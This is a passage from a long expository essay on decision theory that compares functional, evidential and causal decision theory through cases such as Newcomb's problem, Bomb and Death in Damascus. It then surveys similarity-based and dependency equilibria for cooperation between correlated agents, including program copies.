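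To apply the formula, the agent draws a graph of what depends on what, with f as one of the variables. She sets f to one option, follows the arrows, and calculates the expected utility. She repeats this for the other options, and the option with the highest expected utility becomes the actual output of f. In the table, c is the probability of cancer, and "giving up the $1,000" means cooperating, taking one box or not smoking.

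| Problem | What depends on f | Giving up the $1,000 | Taking the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | Both players' acts | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | The act and the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Smoking lesion | The act only | $1,000,000 × (1 − c) | $1,000,000 × (1 − c) + $1,000 |

In the twin dilemma, setting f to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect. The agent therefore cooperates.

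In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on f because the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if f is "one box" and 0.01 if f is "both". An agent who follows FDT leaves the extra thousand, even though she is already 99% sure that the opaque box is full, because taking both boxes would mean a different output of f, and with that output the box would probably have been empty. She can reason this way without believing that any signal travels back in time.

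EDT gives the same figures as FDT in these two problems (in the first, when the copies are exact), and the theories differ only in the lesion problem. Whether the agent has the lesion doesn't depend on f, so under FDT she uses the same c for both options and smokes. Under a simple version of EDT, c is higher if she smokes, so she abstains.

That calculation leaves out the lesion's effect on the agent's utilities. The lesion makes people love smoking, which also changes the function she computes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow for two functions, one for people who enjoy smoking and one for people who mildly dislike it, and stipulate that the agent can't tell which is hers. An agent who does enjoy it then finds smoking better by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion, so she still smokes. They concede that the set-up is contrived and unfair to EDT. In a population that followed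 EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't correlate with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

### Cases against the two older theories

Their preferred case against EDT withstands the tickle defence. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if she has termites or would pay, but not both. The letter explains this arrangement.

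If the letter arrives and she pays, she can infer that the house is sound; if she refuses, she can infer that it has termites. So under EDT she pays. Knowing her own inclinations perfectly makes no difference, because the rule for sending the letter links her choice to the state of the house. Under FDT, the arrival of the letter depends on f but the termites don't. If there is a 10% chance of termites, a homeowner who would pay loses $100,900 on average, and one who would refuse loses $100,000, so under FDT she refuses, as she would under CDT.

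Barnett considers a reply on behalf of EDT, which asks why the agent should regard the forecast but not the termites as depending on her choice, when both lie in the past. He answers that the forecast reflects how she decides and the termites don't. The averages support him if one compares homeowners before any letters go out. Among those who have received the letter, however, the ones who pay are better off, and an evidential theorist will say that this is the comparison that matters to someone holding the letter.

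*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) concentrates on CDT. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already perfectly predicted where the man will be and will wait there. If the man survives, he gains the equivalent of $1,000. Under CDT, the surer he is that he will choose one city, the better the other looks.

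Now someone offers him, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide, he has a 50% chance of living, and without it he is certain to die. But if he follows causal decision theory, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice. However confident he is that Death is in one city rather than the other, at least one city seems to give him a 50% chance of living or better, worth $500 or more. Using the coin is worth $499 after its price, so he declines it. Under FDT, Death's location depends on f, so staying and fleeing are each worth nothing, and he buys the coin.

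In a related case, the man can also climb Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 if Death meets him there and −$1 if Death doesn't. Wherever Death is waiting, either city would be better than the mountain. Under CDT he therefore never climbs, and he dies with nothing. Under both FDT and EDT he climbs and gets $500, so these cases count against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT.

Levinstein and Soares also discuss a case in which agents who do what FDT recommends fare badly. A citizen can shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of everyone else shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters lose nearly 17 on average. A simple version of EDT recommends not shooting.

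In Levinstein and Soares's reading of the case, the lesion sometimes overrides a person's reasoning but doesn't change what the reasoning concludes. The probability of a lesion then stays at 20% whatever f is. When her reasoning is in control, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so under FDT she shoots. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors the decision doesn't control. Lewis gave much the same answer when asked why two-boxers aren't rich.

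Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for FDT mainly on how much utility agents get. They hold that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT often does better. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. FDT comes out ahead only on a reading of "depends" made to fit it. Comparing winnings therefore can't settle which kind of dependence matters, because we must already know that to decide which winnings to compare.

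### A function that could not have answered otherwise

Suppose that f outputs "cooperate" in the twin dilemma. It does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so there is no possible world in which the same function outputs "defect" given the same input. Yet to evaluate defecting, an agent who follows FDT has to ask what would happen if f did output "defect". A conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible is called a counterpossible, and the agent has to tell the true ones from the false ones.

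Classical logic doesn't help, because everything follows from a contradiction. Barnett shows the difficulty by trying to state the definition exactly. On his reconstruction, subjunctive dependence covers ordinary causation, the link between a function's output and the agent's physical act, and anything that follows logically from a statement of that output. Suppose the function f in fact outputs A. To evaluate B, the agent assumes that f outputs B. This assumption contradicts a mathematical truth, so she can derive from it that B leads to a better outcome than A could, and she could recommend any act by the same method.

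Schwarz also objects that if someone is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and supposes something the axioms refute, their probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. Schwarz adds that it is unclear whether f would still have given the same answers to other problems if it had given a different answer to this one. If its other answers would also have changed, an agent might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

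Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason about a conjecture before they know whether it is true, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. In the formula, the agent follows the arrows of a graph and doesn't derive anything from a false statement. That stops the contradiction from spreading, but only because whoever drew the graph had already decided what depends on f. Researchers have methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that no such method exists for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

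They also argue that causal theorists face the same problem. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, yet a causal theorist imagines her performing others. If imagining a different output is illegitimate, so is imagining a different act. Schwarz disagrees, because someone who imagines a person taking one box normally imagines a world in which her decision function outputs "one box" too, and such worlds are possible. Determinism does cause problems for CDT, as Ahmed's bets on the past showed, but a different act is impossible only given the actual past and laws, whereas a different output from the same function is impossible whatever the past and laws.

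Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the problem arises only on a strong assumption. Suppose Ann has eight coins in her pocket. The number of coins in her pocket could have been odd, because she might have had seven, even though the number eight couldn't have been odd. Similarly, an agent could have used a different function, even though a particular function couldn't have had a different output. If "my decision function" means whichever function the agent uses, then "if my decision function output 'defect'" describes an ordinary possibility.

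The difficulty returns for an agent who is certain that she would be using this function whatever it output. Few people know themselves that well. Kocurek suggests that someone might gain such certainty after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or that a theorist might be so convinced of a decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. Such certainty is a more reasonable assumption for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the kind of agent FDT's developers originally had in mind.

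For such agents, Kocurek proposes to treat an impossible supposition as a shift in what the agent's words mean. The agent considers interpretations of her own terms on which "f outputs 'defect'" is true, and asks what else is true on them. The theorist who describes her keeps the ordinary meanings of "and" and "not", so her probabilities can still obey the usual axioms. This answers Schwarz's worry about probability. Kocurek admits that there are very many possible interpretations and that context has to determine which are reasonable. This matters in the twin dilemma, where the agent has a reason to cooperate only if she reinterprets her twin's calculation along with her own.

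### Replacing the impossible supposition

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary contingent claim. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar variant, in which she imagines making her decisions with a different function, and argue that it gains nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function. To make the forecast match her choice, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts the old function behaves as if it had given the new function's answer, which brings back the impossible supposition.

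Their argument seems too hasty when the predictor has examined the agent beforehand. If she had been a different kind of agent, the examination would have gone differently and, through ordinary causation, produced a different forecast. Kocurek thinks the contingent reading is arguably enough to give the verdicts FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

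The twin dilemma is harder because, if the agent had been someone who defects, her twin might still have been someone who cooperates. To suppose that both would defect, she has to imagine a change in whatever made them alike, such as a shared upbringing or manufacturer. But if she may vary the common causes of her act, she needs a reason not to vary the lesion in the smoking lesion problem as well.

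In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) stipulates that the twins choose alike. He replaces f with a similar function that does have the output in question, and makes the replacement in every process subjunctively linked to the agent. This removes the contradiction, but it requires already knowing which processes are linked, and he leaves open how similar the new function must be. He also suggests that the agent could set aside some of what she knows about herself, including what she will decide, until several possibilities are consistent with what she still assumes, and then pick the best.

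A more statistical approach counts only the correlations that would remain if an engineer chose the agent's program and left everything else as it was. The engineer's choice is independent of the lesion, so smoking would no longer be correlated with cancer. A predictor who reads the program would still forecast the agent's decision correctly, so the correlation between decision and prediction counts.

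The test is harder to apply when the method of prediction is less direct. Suppose a predictor only counts how often the agent took one box in a hundred earlier games, without ever looking at her program. If the agent has run the same program throughout, a different program would have produced a different record, and the correlation remains. If the engineer installs the new program after those games, the record stays the same and the correlation disappears. The twins' correlation likewise remains if the engineer programs both of them and disappears if he programs only one, so the result depends on what he is allowed to change.

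Schwarz objects more generally that building a successful agent and choosing well are different tasks. If somebody meant to punish followers of FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build one, but that wouldn't make FDT wrong. In a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent who follows CDT and cares about other people. Like the generous player facing a stranger, this agent would cooperate with her twin without relying on any correlation.

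### A bomb in plain sight

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) presents the most discussed objection to FDT. In its case Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, the predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't influence anyone else.

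Under FDT she takes Left. If f were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, there would have been no bomb, and she would have saved $100. MacAskill replies that she can see the bomb. He defends Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should take the option with the most utility. CDT and EDT both satisfy this principle here, and under either theory she pays the $100.

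Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that one should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone has seen a bomb. An agent disposed to take Left meets the bomb about once in a trillion trillion cases, while one disposed to take Right almost always loses $100. The disposition to take Left therefore has the smaller expected loss unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski holds that a decision problem should include a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that one should evaluate agents on the whole procedure.

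Another reader of the essay noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left. An agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and she can take Right without changing the forecast. The objection therefore works only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to assess a choice by how well the agent does in worlds she knows she isn't in. He and Demski disagree about a feature of FDT that plays no part in the twin dilemma. Under CDT and EDT, an agent discards the possibilities that her observations rule out. Under FDT, she keeps them and considers the output of f for what she observes, so when she evaluates Left, she imagines not seeing a bomb. She could give up this treatment of observations and keep subjunctive dependence. She would then take Right, because she can see the bomb,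 and still cooperate with her twin, whose choice she hasn't seen.

Bomb is therefore an objection to giving weight to branches that didn't happen, and it doesn't bear on the link between copies. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It keeps FDT's practical recommendations but attributes the disputed ones to a separate consideration, something like cooperation with one's past self.

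Schwarz's own counterexamples have the same feature. In one, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he will never be in such a position again. Under FDT he refuses, because blackmailers who could predict his refusal would mostly have left him alone. Schwarz answers that the person is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer choose to avoid it. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the demand is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment less than 0.1% of the time.

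In Schwarz's other case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has children, even though he already exists. One of Schwarz's readers replied that a family of FDT followers is at least more likely to exist. Schwarz doesn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT followers do better than CDT followers.

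### Which function does a brain compute?

Another of MacAskill's objections concerns the link between copies. He imagines a foreign calculator just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill holds that the physical facts favour neither description. The same would be true of a brain and a predictor's simulation of it, so whether the agent should take one box would depend on an arbitrary reading of the symbols.

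A good reply to this example is that the agent doesn't need to decide whether the functions are identical. She needs to know only how the other system's behaviour would vary with the output of f. On either description, anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, and a different sum would change both displays. Levinstein and Soares allow for such cases when they write that Death might consult an appointment book instead of running a copy of the man's reasoning.

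MacAskill's worry about unintended matches is harder to dismiss. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in the mapping, almost any process will qualify. If some part of the American economy happened to match f, a different output of f would mean a different economy, and the agent would have to take that into account. One could exclude mappings so elaborate that they do the calculation themselves. But that requires a standard for what counts as too elaborate, and people with different standards might disagree about whether a rough simulation of the agent was running her function.

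### When a small change in the predictor changes the verdict

MacAskill also argues that FDT makes too much depend on how the prediction is made. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor might go by nationality alone. Nothing in that method resembles the agent's reasoning, so under FDT she takes both boxes. Yet the original appeal of taking one box didn't seem to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

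Levinstein and Soares accept FDT's verdict that an agent should take both boxes when a similar predictor knows that 99% of blue-eyed people do so and looks only at eye colour. As with the forecast based on a home town, an agent who knows the method and her own eye colour gets no further evidence about the prediction from her choice, so EDT also tells her to take both boxes. In such cases, the theories disagree only if she doesn't know the method or doesn't know the relevant fact about herself.

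But the boundary is difficult to draw. Levinstein and Soares also hold that if Death is reliable, his forecast depends on the man's algorithm, however he makes it. Yet a predictor who goes by eye colour could be just as reliable. The two predictors differ in whether their forecasts would have been different if f had been different, and we can't tell that from a record of successes.

MacAskill objects that this makes FDT's verdicts change abruptly. Suppose that some bodily state inclines people to take one box and also, by a blind physical process, causes a million to be in that box. Under FDT the agent takes both boxes, as with the lesion. Now suppose that a person inspects the state and puts the money in. This looks like prediction, so FDT's supporters will presumably want the agent to take one box. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which the inspector understands less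 and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in that series, a tiny physical change would reverse the verdict.

One reply is that CDT has jumps too, since a small change in wiring can determine whether an act has any influence on a box. A better reply is that the verdict can change without any jump in the expected utilities. Let s be the amount by which the probability of the million would rise if f were "one box" instead of "both". Taking one box is better when 1,000,000s exceeds 1,000, that is, when s is above 0.001. If s increases gradually along the series, the two options are almost equally good where the verdict changes, so it matters little which one is chosen there.

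For this to work, s must be able to take intermediate values. Levinstein and Soares's general formula provides one way, by letting an agent who is unsure which graph is correct average over the possibilities. If she is 10% confident that a 99% accurate predictor's forecast depends on f, and 90% confident that it doesn't, s is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. MacAskill can reply that being unsure about the graph presupposes a fact about which graph is correct, and that there may be no such fact for a half-understanding inspector.

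### Similar but not identical

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function. Two functions that differ for a single input are different functions, even if that input never comes up, so the definition, read literally, gives no link between an agent and a copy with one trivial alteration. They avoid this by saying that an imperfect model weakens the interdependence without eliminating it. Levinstein and Soares likewise want the output of a decent approximation to vary with the output of the original. They acknowledge that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms, and that nobody has a complete one.

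Two procedures can agree on the problem at hand without being subjunctively dependent, as when two players both cooperate but one reasoned carefully and the other tossed a coin. Sharing most of their reasoning isn't enough either, because two programs might be identical up to a last line that reverses the answer in one of them.

A more promising idea is to look for a part of the reasoning that both players share. Suppose the other player follows the same core reasoning as the agent with probability s, and otherwise acts on an unrelated habit. If the core reasoning concluded "cooperate" instead of "defect", the probability that the other player cooperates would rise by s. Under FDT, cooperating then beats defecting by 1,000,000s − 1,000. This is EDT's result for the twin dilemma with s in place of d. The two theories agree whenever shared reasoning is the only source of the correlation.

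Among the 100 pairs of similar players, however, d was 0.7, and the players might be alike for several reasons. If shared reasoning accounted for all of the correlation, cooperating would be ahead by $699,000 under both theories. If it accounted for only 0.2 of the 0.7, and something like a common temperament accounted for the rest, the lead under FDT would fall to $199,000. If it accounted for none, the agent would defect under FDT but would still cooperate under EDT unless she already knew her own temperament.

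With payoffs like these, even a small shared part is enough, so an agent may know what to do without knowing s precisely. When the payoffs are closer, she needs the value of s, and the 100 pairs don't provide it. An experimenter can measure causal influence by changing one player's act and watching the other, but nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input to see what follows.

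## How similar must the other agent be?

In the twin dilemma, even a tiny correlation is enough to justify cooperating under EDT, because the other player's cooperation is worth a thousand times what one's own costs. Game theorists usually choose payoffs that are closer together. In a common version, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Let p and q again be the probabilities that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates and if she defects. Then

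V(cooperate) = 2p
V(defect) = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1.

Cooperating has an expected payoff 2d − 1 higher than defecting, so it is better only if d exceeds 1/2. For the 100 pairs of similar players, d was 0.7, so cooperating would be worth 1.8 and defecting 1.4. The threshold is the same under FDT, but only the part of d that comes from shared reasoning counts. Under CDT, defecting is better by 1 whatever d is.

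In this game, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If these amounts are k and g, an agent who cooperates gives up k and can expect to receive dg more from the other player than if she defects. She should therefore cooperate when d exceeds k/g. Kundu and colleagues kept k at 1 and raised g to 5 and then to 10, which lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/5 and then to 1/10.

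| Payoffs, from highest to lowest | Cost of cooperating | Gift to the other player | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 6, 5, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 11, 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 10 | 1/10 |
| Twin dilemma | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1/1,000 |

In some prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the other agent does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates when this agent cooperates, and q is the probability that it cooperates when this agent defects, the expected payoff of cooperating minus that of defecting is 3p − 4q − 1. When p is 0.4 and q is 0, cooperating is better by 0.2. When p is 1 and q is 0.6, it is worse by 0.4, although the difference d = p − q is 0.4 in both cases. In such games the agent has to know p and q separately.

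The number of players also affects how similar the agents must be. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a game from Hofstadter in which 20 people receive the same letter. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives herself $5. Each gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. An agent whose choice has the same correlation d with each of the other 19 should cooperate if 38d exceeds 5, so a d of about 0.13 is enough.

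Adding players can make cooperation harder. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and split equally among all players. If the factor is 1.5, the threshold is 1/3 for two players and 1/2 for three, and it approaches 2/3 as the group grows. A larger group has more potential contributors, but each player gets a smaller share of every contribution. In Hofstadter's game, by contrast, each cooperator gives everyone $2 regardless of the number of players.

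### Similarity equilibrium

These calculations take p and q as given. Game theorists also want to know whether the players' expectations fit what the players do. Their standard test is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing her own while the others kept theirs. Kundu and colleagues change the assumption that the others keep theirs. In their similarity equilibrium, everyone starts with the same strategy, which may involve choosing at random. A player who considers switching assumes that each other player will make the same switch with a probability called the similarity score, and will otherwise keep the original strategy. The strategy is an equilibrium if, on that assumption, no player could gain by switching.

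With two players, the score is d. Suppose both players would defect, and one of them considers cooperating. The other will cooperate with probability d if she cooperates, and with probability zero if she defects.

If the score is 0, no other player follows when one switches strategy, so the definition reduces to the Nash equilibrium. If it is 1, everyone follows, so in equilibrium the players must be using the shared strategy that gives each of them the highest payoff. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the score is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when it is above 1/2.

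Similarity can also help players who only need to coordinate. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 5 to each, or each can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt hares. But if one hunter's switch to the stag means the other switches too with probability d, the hunter who switches expects 5d. This is more than 3 once d exceeds 3/5, and the only remaining equilibrium is then for both to hunt the stag.

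High similarity doesn't always produce the best outcome. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In equilibrium, each goes straight 10% of the time when d is 0, about 3% when d is 0.5, and 0% only when d is 1.

Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the players can lose in this way. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In a similarity equilibrium with n players and the same score d for every pair, each player gets at least what she would get if everyone used the best common strategy, minus R(1 − dⁿ⁻¹). This is because if she switched to that strategy, all the others would join her with probability dⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise she would get at most R less. At d = 0.9, this limit is 10%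 of R for two players and 61% for ten.

That rapid growth comes from assuming that each of the others decides separately whether to join. If all ten players ran the same program and nine of them would either all join or all stay put, the possible loss would be 10% of R for a group of any size. We can't tell which assumption is right from a similarity score for each pair.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium at intermediate scores. An example is rock, paper, scissors in which a win is worth 2 points, a loss −2, and a match 1. If both players always choose rock, a player who switches to paper expects 2(1 − d) + d points, which is more than 1 unless d is 1. If they choose at random instead, they match too rarely, and a player can gain by settling on one option in the hope that the other will do the same. So for every d strictly between 0 and 1, players have a reason to leave any strategy.

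Another example is a pricing game with two sellers, each of whom picks a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Let d be the probability that the other seller makes the same change. When both charge 2, a seller who raises its price to 5 expects to earn 5d, so the low price is unstable if d is above 2/5. At any higher shared price, a seller expects to gain by undercutting by 1 if d is below 1/2, so no shared price is stable when d is between 2/5 and 1/2.

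An agent in such a game still has a best choice. If she has definite probabilities for what the other player will do given each of her own options, one option has the highest expected utility (or several tie). But the game lacks a strategy that both players can expect and still want to follow. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly to describe how language models reason.

### Superrationality and dependency equilibria

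A similarity equilibrium takes the similarity score as an input and doesn't explain where it comes from. Hofstadter attributed the similarity to shared rationality, comparing players to children doing the same sum, and called this way of thinking superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) describes the method. The players assume that a symmetric game has exactly one rational strategy and infer that everyone will use it, so they compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing and pick the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, they compare a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate.

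In effect, superrationality sets d at 1. The players needn't be copies, share a history or know each other, so long as each is rational and knows that the others are. But matching choices alone don't lead to cooperation, since under CDT even exact copies defect. A player must also treat her conclusion as settling whether everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar ways of deciding, since outside a thought experiment no authority certifies that everyone is rational. Even if he received a letter certifying this, he would not think his choice almost determined everyone else's.

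*Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) allows any degree of correlation. A joint probability distribution over the players' acts is a dependency equilibrium if every act a player might perform maximises her conditional expected utility. For example, suppose 80 pairs of players face a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both players cooperate in 30 pairs, both defect in 30, only the first cooperates in 10, and only the second cooperates in 10. The probability that the other player cooperates is then 0.75 given that one cooperates (p) and 0.25 given that one defects (q). The difference between them, d, is exactly 1/2, so each act is worth 1.5 and players are willing to do either.

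The economist Robert Aumann had already introduced correlated equilibrium, in which a device picks a combination of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. A player who considers disobeying assumes the other will still obey. In the prisoner's dilemma she can therefore always gain 1 by defecting, so correlated equilibrium never permits cooperation. In a dependency equilibrium, by contrast, her expectations about the other player change with the act she considers.

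Mutual cooperation is harder to handle because, if nobody ever defects, probabilities conditional on defection are undefined. Spohn therefore treats it as the limit of cases in which both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, as ε shrinks towards zero. In each of these cases, anyone who defects meets a defector and gets 1, while cooperators get 2, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

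If the players' rare defections were independent, a defector would almost always meet a cooperator and get 3. But Spohn's definition requires only that some series supports the equilibrium, so a series with independent defections doesn't rule out cooperation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a different series supports it. The theory therefore permits cooperation but doesn't require it, and its case for cooperation depends on a correlation that nobody would ever observe.

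Mathematicians have since refined how they treat such limiting cases. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions. Spohn's definition includes every Nash equilibrium, at least in games with two players and two acts each, but *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that a stricter definition does not. Even simple cases involve quadratic equations, and *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes Spohn's warning that computing these equilibria is "a messy business".

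Such equilibria are also very common. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match. In one dependency equilibrium, the coins always match, with both showing heads half the time and tails the other half. Bob always loses, but he expects to lose whichever side he shows, so neither choice is better for him. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends one of Spohn's theorems to a broad class of games. The extended theorem implies that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players and harms none is a dependency equilibrium. Something other than the definition must therefore explain why the players have one set of correlated expectations and not another.

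Spohn explains the correlation between the players' acts by a common cause. He admits that he dismissed dependency equilibria when he first thought of them in 1982, because they seemed to require each player's act to influence the other's. He later dealt with this as he had dealt with Newcomb's problem, by adding the players' decision states to the causal graph. If these states are causally entangled, cooperation is at least a rational possibility. But players in separate rooms can be entangled only through something in their past, and we can't tell what that is from the probabilities alone.

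### Similarity that players observe or infer

Another approach is to show the players how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues imagine two people who each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number indicating how much the two differ. In the simplest example, each person chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

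If both people choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate. If one of them lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Her policy then defects when the noise exceeds 0.8, or 20% of the time, and the other policy defects when it exceeds 0.9, or 10% of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she gains 0.2 from her own policy's defections and loses 0.2 from the other's, so she breaks even. If the gift were greater than 2, she would lose by lowering her threshold. The break-even point is the same as at d = 1/2 because the other policy's defection rate rises half as much as hers.

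The reason for cooperating is different, though, because her choice of threshold affects the number that the other policy receives, and so influences what it does. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept this equilibrium. The same reasoning doesn't apply to two agents who are already in separate rooms and receive no signal.

The result also depends on how one measures the difference between the players. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that a suitable measure can support any outcome in which each player does better than the worst the other could force on her. For example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. Under further conditions, including a symmetric game and a measure on which copies count as the most similar, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

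Agents might also have to work out how similar they are. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent is uncertain what kind of agent it is, so its own choice can be evidence about others. Meulemans and colleagues attribute similarity between agents to a shared origin or to independent discovery.

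In one of their examples, two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma many times. Each cares only about the present round (δ = 0), so every round is like a one-shot game, except that the programs can learn from earlier rounds. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each begins with a probability α that it is, and otherwise treats the other as an unrelated program picked at random. At first both defect. Let m be the probability that a program picked at random would have defected in every round so far. The probability that the other is a copy has then risen to

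α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This probability is also d, because a copy makes the same choice and an unrelated program chooses independently. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both programs therefore start cooperating once the probability exceeds 1/2, and they keep cooperating. If α is 0.05, they start when m falls below about 0.053. If more than that proportion of all programs would defect forever against a defector, the copies never cooperate.

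Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including those about how its act is correlated with others', and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong. Two unrelated agents who each believe "the other cooperates only if I do" will both cooperate, so they will never discover what would have happened if one had defected.

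An embedded equilibrium is stricter because all the agents must use the same probabilities for what would accompany an act that nobody performs, and these probabilities must reflect actual relationships between the agents, such as genetic kinship or a rule that a program must play against itself. Spohn left these probabilities open by allowing any series of nearby cases. Here the relationships determine them, but someone still has to specify the relationships. If the agents are unrelated, the only embedded equilibrium in the one-shot dilemma is the Nash equilibrium, mutual defection.

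Meulemans and colleagues also suggest that agents should give α a high value because a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take copies seriously before seeing any evidence. It is less helpful when an agent already knows that the other player has a different maker and needs to judge how similarly two different programs reason.

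### When the players are in different positions

Even in a symmetric game, players have to decide what counts as the same choice. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who settles on the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If everyone followed it, he would do very well. But the other players have no reason to favour Dennis. A player called Dana who reasons the same way will settle on "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". Dennis and Dana are both making an exception for themselves, and if everyone does that, everyone defects.

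In an asymmetric game, the players may not even have the same options. Oesterheld's example has three players who exchange cake without communicating.

| Player | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

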